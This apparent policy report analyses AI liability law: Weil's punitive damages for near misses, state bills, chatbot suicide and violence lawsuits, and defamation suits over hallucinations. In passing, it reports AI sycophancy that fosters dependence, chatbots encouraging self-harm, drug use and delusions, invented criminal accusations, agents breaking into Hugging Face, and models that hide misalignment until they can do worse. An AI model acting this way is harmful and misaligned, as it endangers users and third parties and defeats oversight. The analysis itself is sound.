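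Gilrein (2026), testifying for the trade group TechNet, argued that strict liability, which applies regardless of care, "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures." Under the deterrence model, however, strict liability gives firms a reason to invest in any precaution that works, because a firm with fewer accidents pays less. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes the better objection that strict liability would duplicate insurance cover, and that the added cost could exceed the safety benefit to the people it is meant to protect.

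Strict liability still fails when the damages would be more than the developer can pay. For those risks, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are compensable harms that show a much larger one could easily have happened. The developer would pay these for the catastrophe it had risked, in addition to compensating the victims. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, now the subject of a lawsuit, may be a real near miss.

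In Weil's clinical trial example, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the punitive damages for one claimant, S, as

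S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause.

EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

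Suppose a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm, so N is $100 million. The developer expects 20 near-miss cases, each with $1 million in compensatory damages. If the elasticities are equal, the developer pays $5 million in punitive damages in each case. Now suppose that an agent deceived someone in ten of the cases, which have an elasticity of 0.9, and misread an instruction in the other ten, which have an elasticity of 0.1. The average elasticity is 0.5, so the developer pays punitive damages of $9 million in each deception case and $1 million in each misreading case, which still total $100 million.

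This fixed total is Weil's best answer to the selection claim. If the developer patches only the misreading problem, it saves $10 million in compensation, but the full $100 million in punitive damages is then divided among the ten deception cases. The developer can lower its expected punitive damages only by reducing the risk of catastrophe or eliminating all near misses.

Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky had already argued in 1998 for setting punitive damages by the multiplier described earlier, 1/q. That method makes a firm pay for harms it has already caused but not paid for. It does not work for an uninsurable catastrophe, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay even the award without the multiplier. Weil would instead make the firm pay in a different, smaller case.

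Weil's formula also needs to account for the chance that no near miss happens. Weil thinks CT is fairly easy to estimate, since the developer will probably withdraw the system after a near miss and the court can count the harm done. But counting only the harm done can make the award far too small. If the injuries in the clinical trial had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a $2 billion award would add only $200 million to the developer's expected costs. The award would have to be $20 billion to add the full $2 billion.

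### The limit on punitive damages

The fewer near misses a developer expects, the larger each award has to be. The figures below use the same $100 million risk and $1 million in compensatory damages per case.

| Expected near misses | Punitive damages per case | Ratio to compensatory damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $5 million | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | $100 million | 100 to 1 |
| 0.1 | $1 billion | 1,000 to 1 |

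Only the first ratio fits comfortably within current constitutional law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that had handled a claim in bad faith, where compensatory damages were $1 million. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary punishment. An award of 100 to 1 for a single near miss would be hard to defend under that rule, and Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 to 1. If courts allowed at most 9 to 1, they could charge the developer in the table the full $100 million only if it expected at least 12 near misses.

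The Court said in *State Farm* that a higher ratio may be acceptable when especially bad conduct causes only a small economic loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim much more. Weil could cite *TXO*, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court said that only potential harm to the claimant counts, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the harm in N would fall on people outside the case, so this rule may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio.

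Weil's proposal would also have to overcome the requirement of malice or recklessness. State legislatures could abolish that requirement, and Weil thinks a statute that warned companies in advance might ease the due process problem. A warning would remove the surprise, but it would not obviously satisfy *Philip Morris*. Weil does not expect courts to make the change themselves, since they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's proposal either.

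Another difficulty is that, in almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Under a literal reading of this rule, a quick and painless human extinction would produce no damages, because no relatives would survive. Weil doubts that a court would read the rule that literally, but he still wants legislatures to change it.

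### If warning shots are rare or easy to remove

Even without a constitutional limit, a developer can pay only so much per case. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths.

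Weil concedes that his scheme fails if developers and their insurers are confident that near misses won't happen. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something much worse may never cause a near miss. He replies that the scheme can work as long as companies expect near misses, even if none occur. Some misaligned systems may reveal themselves because they have short-term goals and do nothing to avoid being caught, and others may attempt something ambitious and fail. Even if a particular system would give no warning, a very similar one might, so the developer would still have a reason for caution. This last reply is persuasive while developers cannot predict how their models will fail, but it becomes weaker as they get better at ruling out small failures.

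He also worries that firms might "iron out" the compensable cases without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula discourages partial suppression, since a developer that cuts its expected near misses from 20 to 12 still faces $100 million in punitive damages. But a developer that eliminates them all faces no punitive damages. With a ratio limit, even partial suppression would save money. If the limit is 9 to 1, a developer that expects ten near misses faces $90 million in punitive damages, and preventing each near miss saves $9 million, even if the catastrophic risk stays the same.

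The elasticity weight is supposed to direct the money towards harms whose prevention also reduces the larger risk. In the clinical trial, however, the elasticity could be high if the court has in mind training the AI not to deceive people, or close to zero if it has in mind just barring the AI from contacting participants. The legal article *Litigating Catastrophe* argues more generally that lawsuits reduce catastrophic risk when no regulation addresses the risk and the suit targets both the party creating it and its underlying cause, and that they may increase the risk under the opposite conditions.

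### Putting a number on the catastrophe

Weil suggests that evaluators look at specific ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. For example, a 10% chance of the first and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the second give the 1-in-10,000 risk used above. If the developer's expert puts each figure ten times lower, N falls from $100 million to $1 million.

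Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of how large that risk is, and that a jury will know more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But he also says that evaluators should not raise their estimates merely because the harm happened, since the developer could not have known that it would. On AXRP, he reconciled the two positions by explaining that the failure can show what the developer should have noticed earlier. A jury that has just heard from injured people may find it hard to separate what the failure shows from the fact that the harm happened.

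He argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to the average award. But this argument also requires developers to be able to pay the highest awards. Suppose half of juries would award $1 billion and half $19 billion against a firm that can pay $10 billion. The average award is $10 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $5.5 billion.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and suspects that developers might consider strong legal teams a more reliable investment than safety. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a stricter formula, which increases punitive damages with the number of features in a case that appear on a list of dangerous ones. Weil finds the list arbitrary and thinks juries would still need a lot of discretion because, for example, a system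 can be partly self-improving.

### Other ways to charge for the risk

Trout would charge developers before anything goes wrong. They would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on regular surveys of experts and the developers themselves. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the programme could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. If the fee matched the expected harm, the developer in the example would pay $100 million even if no near miss ever happened. This is an advantage over Weil's scheme, though the fee would depend on forecasts made before anyone had seen the system fail.

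A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. The companies would then have a reason to monitor each other, though even their combined assets would not cover the largest catastrophes.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. The bill could deter disasters near that threshold, since an insured developer could pay $1 billion for 100 deaths at $10 million each. It would do much less to deter uninsurable disasters, because it doesn't include punitive damages for near misses.

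Weil would also make liability insurance compulsory. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as with medicines.

### What courts and legislatures have done

As of late 2026, no court or legislature appears to have adopted punitive damages for uninsurable AI risks. A July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI found that judges had relied mainly on existing doctrine, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

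Legislators have taken more interest in strict liability. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), a bill that Weil publicly supported, would have made developers of very large models strictly liable when those models injured people other than their users. It applied only if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. The Assembly's 2026 bill of the same title dropped the size threshold and covered users too.

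Both versions protected developers when a system performed worse than its user expected without any such misconduct, so they targeted misaligned behaviour more directly than an ordinary product claim does. Neither provided for punitive damages, and the 2026 bill failed (Castro, 2026, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*). A similar New York bill was in committee in January 2026 (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*).

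Michigan's legislature has considered punitive damages for harm that chatbots do to minors, according to *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, but not for catastrophes that might have happened. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would instead protect developers from liability for catastrophic harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

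Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes that if lawmakers become worried enough about AI to consider bans or moratoria, making companies pay for the risks they create will look like the moderate option.

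## Suits over deaths and self-harm linked to chatbots

None of the suits over deaths and self-harm appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. But some have settled, and the two main defendants, Character Technologies and OpenAI, changed their chatbots while cases were pending.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of using the app. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to it within a couple of months. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and later struck a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

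The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case at the start. They argued mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, and that product liability doesn't apply to Character.AI because it is a service. In May 2025 the judge rejected both arguments for the time being (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025).

The judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information. But the company still had to show that a language model's output is speech, and it had mostly compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why the comparisons fit. The judge drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier case, which was whether any human has chosen what to express when a company leaves a decision to a language model. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output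 was speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, its account of the case, the free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

The judge allowed Garcia's product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas it conveyed, because courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. Earlier judges had refused to apply product liability to violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Garcia had complained that the app didn't check users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. A developer could fix the first three without changing the model, so this kind of liability may improve the software around a model more than the model itself.

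The judge also let the negligence claim go ahead, although the company argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty of care. Garcia lost her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported.

Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, before any court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Other developers therefore learned little about how much care the law requires of them.

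### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had killed himself that April. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, makes seven claims, including strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

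Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the complaint, it became his closest confidant within months, drew him away from his family and eventually helped him plan his death. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

The most specific allegations concern OpenAI's written instructions for its models. In 2022, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched its GPT-4o model, OpenAI allegedly told ChatGPT to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care. There is a reasonable case for dropping the refusal, which can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, but an instruction never to end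 the conversation is much harder to defend. The family's lawyers call these changes deliberate choices to increase engagement. If a jury agreed, it might find the recklessness required for punitive damages.

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI already had the technology for a safer design. They allege that it could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

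OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing quoted by PC Gamer, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product and cited terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reported.

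The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that a safeguard worked, which will matter when the parents try to prove causation. But they also suggest that the system kept detecting signs of danger while the conversations continued, which is much of the parents' complaint. The terms-of-use defence is more worrying for deterrence. If courts accepted it, a developer could cut its expected liability by rewriting its terms, as with the $5,000 contract clause in the earlier example.

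### Flattery as a defect

Other plaintiffs allege much the same defect as the Raines. They say OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent on it by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, always being available, flattering them, and prolonging conversations. Dependent users have longer conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

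Of the chatbot behaviors at issue in these suits, flattery is the closest to misalignment. Researchers call it sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise users and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit sycophancy, so a sycophantic OpenAI model acts against the company's stated intentions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good.

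User complaints explain that reversal better than liability does, because nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a death. But users don't always object to flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. In the earlier testing example, the threat of losing customers gave the developer another reason to buy a precaution, but here some customers wanted the product that plaintiffs now call defective.

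Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so his parents have to show that GPT-4o was already too flattering. They also allege that OpenAI intended this. If they are right, the model was doing roughly what its developer wanted, regardless of the published rules. Liability would then work by changing the company's aims, which is useful but different from making a model follow its developer's intentions more closely.

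### The coordinated California cases

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* of 3 February 2026 brought together 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, No. 5431. One judge will manage the shared evidence and legal arguments, but each case can still have its own trial.

Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked for this in November 2025, when there were eight cases. Five were over deaths and three over delusions that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. All eight concerned GPT-4o. In four of the death cases, the lawyers also accused OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against encouraging suicide, because a violation would help prove negligence.

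OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge was in place, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait with everyone else. Sceptics who call the pressure from lawsuits weak have this kind of delay in mind. But coordination also helps plaintiffs. Their lawyers expected to question at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of records, which few families could afford alone. OpenAI must pay its own share of the expense even if it wins.

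The campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT.

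Some of the newer cases are about dangerous advice more than emotional dependence. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports that the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose accuse ChatGPT of acting as a "drug coach". Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce her anti-seizure medication. These claims give OpenAI a reason to make its medical answers more accurate or cautious, which is a more conventional reliability problem than flattery.

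### Violence against other people

Plaintiffs have also sued over people whom ChatGPT users killed. In August 2025, a man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. This suit is one of the 12 that the California court coordinated.

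OpenAI also faces a federal suit over the same events. It asked the judge to dismiss or pause that suit because of the state case, but he refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the state case would settle everything (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). OpenAI therefore has legal costs in both cases.

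OpenAI can't easily blame a victim like Adams for misusing ChatGPT or breaking its terms, but it is hard for her estate to show that the company had a duty to protect her from one of its users. The closest precedent in California is *Tarasoff* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. It is unclear whether courts will extend that duty to a chatbot company.

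OpenAI faces suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police. It also faces a suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died.

A duty to warn would give developers a reason to act on what they find, but it could also discourage them from looking, as with testing for risks. A court could limit that problem by asking what a reasonable company would have discovered.

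Suits like these can also make a chatbot's behaviour public. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) stresses that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling. But a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request for blanket secrecy in the Tumbler Ridge suits and ordered key transcripts unsealed, according to Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026). Other families, regulators and customers could learn from those transcripts even if the plaintiffs lost.

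### Suits by states

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, over similar safety concerns. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it knew of serious risks. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and bad tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they mention a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

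A state can usually bring a deception claim under consumer protection law without proving that the product caused a particular death. Courts can also impose civil penalties without calculating each victim's losses. States can therefore sue over flattery that slightly worsens millions of decisions, a harm that private damages suits rarely address. However, a company can respond to a deception claim by promising less. OpenAI, for example, could describe ChatGPT more modestly without changing the model.

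Besides honest advertising, the states want court orders that would make OpenAI modify ChatGPT and strengthen its protections for users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. This demand addresses misalignment more directly than any other in these suits. A judge may hesitate to grant it in a case about misleading consumers, but even a small chance of such an order could worry OpenAI more than a fine.

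### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Character Technologies made several safety changes during this period, but other pressures often came at about the same time as the suits.

| Date | Change | Other events around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the sycophantic GPT-4o update | Complaints from users |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT starts reminding users to take breaks | Press reports of delusions among users |
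| September 2025 | ChatGPT gets parental controls | The Raine suit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s | Suits by families, questions from regulators and a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT starts predicting which users are minors | California's law on companion chatbots takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The order coordinating the California cases |
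| March 2026 | OpenAI announces a "trusted contact" feature for adults | Plaintiffs' lawyers announce more suits |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit and a settlement between Meta and the states over children's safety |

Parental controls let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if the system detects possible distress. Age prediction uses a person's activity on ChatGPT to estimate whether they are under 18, and applies stricter settings if so. A trusted contact receives a notification when an adult user may need support. These measures could prevent deaths, but they don't require any change in how the model itself responds.

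OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the allegedly defective model, ten days after the coordination order. The order can't have caused the removal, because OpenAI had already announced it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that figure was low partly because the company had already restricted the model to paying subscribers.

OpenAI also retrained its models to handle distress better, and published figures on the results in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations in a given week that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared its answers with GPT-4o's found 52%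 fewer undesirable ones. OpenAI estimated that the model was over 95% reliable in long conversations, where the safeguards had been weakest.

When it released GPT-5.2 that December, OpenAI reported further improvements in responses to self-harm, mental distress and emotional reliance. The company ran all these tests itself. It also chose hard cases, so the 91% doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users received a bad answer. The better scores are encouraging, but they don't measure whether users came to less harm. The evidence on parental controls is even weaker. Pinkston (2026) quotes OpenAI as seeing "encouraging engagement from families", which doesn't show how many families use the controls or whether they help.

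### How much credit the lawsuits deserve

The Raine suit more plausibly sped up work that OpenAI already had in mind than prompted it to start. OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress on the day the family sued, announced parental controls a week later and launched them within about a month. Its March 2026 update on mental health discussed new safeguards and the coordinated lawsuits together. But the company is unlikely to have designed parental controls from nothing in a week, and it had introduced break reminders before the Raines sued.

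Regulators and legislators were pressuring AI companies at the same time. The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and minors. OpenAI announced its age-prediction plans on the day of a Senate hearing on the same subject. In October, California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks.

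Character Technologies attributed its ban on open-ended chats for minors to news reports and questions from regulators. It announced the ban a day after two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from using AI companions. The company's explanation is weak evidence of its motives, because a defendant has good reason not to say that a lawsuit made it fix its product.

Meta offers a rough comparison, since it wasn't a leading defendant in the suits over chatbot deaths. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, the company said it would train the chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Press coverage and political pressure can evidently produce similar changes without a wrongful-death suit.

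Lawsuits nevertheless supplied much of the information behind that pressure. In written testimony for the Senate hearing, Garcia (2025) cited her own complaint and Character Technologies' attempt to have it dismissed. The Raines' complaint put their son's conversations with ChatGPT into the news. Without the suits, legislators and reporters would have known less about what the chatbots had told these teenagers. Suits can have this influence without a verdict, but only if families discover the conversations and are willing to make them public.

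## Defamation suits over invented statements

Unlike many of the families who sued over a death, people whom a chatbot falsely accuses can seldom read the conversation, because it appears on a stranger's screen. The usual cause is hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. By June 2026, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh had counted nine US defamation suits over AI output (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In the latest two, the plaintiffs allege that AI summaries exaggerated the accusations in real documents, which is also a common complaint against newspapers.

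### What a claimant must show

A defamation claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact, published it, was at fault, and caused harm. These requirements are harder to apply to a statement that a model makes up for one reader than to a newspaper story that an editor has read and that is printed in thousands of identical copies.

Whether something counts as a statement of fact depends on how a reasonable reader would take it, and chatbots usually come with a warning that they make mistakes. Publication means communicating the statement to somebody other than the claimant. A man who asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he is a convict has no claim over that answer if nobody else sees it. Other users may have received the same answer, but only the developer has the records that would show whether they did.

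The fault requirement depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, judged by the care a reasonable publisher would have taken. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Both tests concern what people at the company knew and did, but no employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The staff know that the model will make some false accusations, but they don't know which ones.

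Once someone tells an AI company that its chatbot falsely calls him a rapist, its employees know about that particular falsehood. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggests that a company which keeps publishing the falsehood after that may have shown actual malice, regardless of the AI's state of mind. A rule that depends on notice gives developers a strong reason to deal with complaints, but much less reason to prevent the first false statement.

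Harm can also be hard to prove, since an accusation does little damage to a person's reputation if only one reader sees it and doesn't believe it. Some states presume harm for certain kinds of accusation, while others require evidence.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind. A judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, according to Ballard Spahr (2024), but OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence.

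The judge gave several separate grounds for the ruling, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes them at length. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings about it, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. He worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

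Walters also failed to prove negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that it was careless to release a model known to hallucinate. The judge answered that this standard would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care would then allow a developer to run a model like ChatGPT. Weil wants to use strict liability to close this gap in negligence law.

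As a public figure, Walters also had to show actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce hallucination, and Walters did not rebut this testimony. Finally, he admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

Quinn Emanuel considers the decision reassuring for developers but narrow. Goldman thinks little can be learned from the case because it was so weak. He also points out that if negligence is judged by industry practice, a company as dominant as OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard because it largely sets that practice.

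### The American suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had a stronger case than Walters that the developer had been told about the false statement. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to his complaint, Meta let the falsehood continue for months after he reported it. The two sides settled about four months after he sued (Haynes Boone, *Defamation in the AI Age*, 2026), and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias.

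Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with 200 employees, has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The company is also less likely than a radio host or an activist to count as a public figure, so it may have to prove only negligence.

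Wolf River sued Google in state court in March 2025, and the first ten months of the case decided only which court would hear it. Google had the case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back in January 2026. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports the judge's reason, which was that Google waited too long after a letter demanding more than $24 million alerted it that it could move the case.

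Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in Delaware in October 2025. Google responded that his complaints mostly concerned hallucinations in its Bard chatbot that it had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But the 22 statements he is suing over all date from August to October 2025. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of assault and that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg.

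On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls Delaware's rules on this point unusually permissive, so the ruling is weak evidence of his chances at trial.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who read the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about them, and that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not reasonably call the AI a habitual liar and also rely on its word. Starbuck also alleged that the AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called this theory sensational but would not rule it out before seeing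 evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, identifies the theory as the unusual feature of the case.

Google's objection is sound, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal conviction can just as easily invent a user count or a confession. Google's internal records would be much better evidence of both, and Starbuck's lawyers can now ask for them because the suit survived.

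Starbuck's more ordinary argument is that Google had notice. He complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to it on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, but she accepted that they might help to prove actual malice if the people responsible for the AI's output knew of the falsehoods and did nothing. Starbuck will eventually have to prove what those people knew, since it isn't enough that somebody at Google had been told. That requirement could reward a company for keeping complaints away from its engineers, although Adams declined to assume that Google's legal department had no responsibility for the output.

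Google also cited the *Walters* decision and its own warnings to users. Adams set both aside for now, because the Georgia judge had ruled on a full record and nobody had yet established what warnings Google's users saw.

### The Munich ruling

German law offers an easier route. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich ruled for two related publishers against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. When someone typed the name of one publisher's shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then affirmed the suggestion of a scam and described subscription traps and unexpected bills for business listings, sent after supposed phone calls. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and one article it cited did not mention the publishers.

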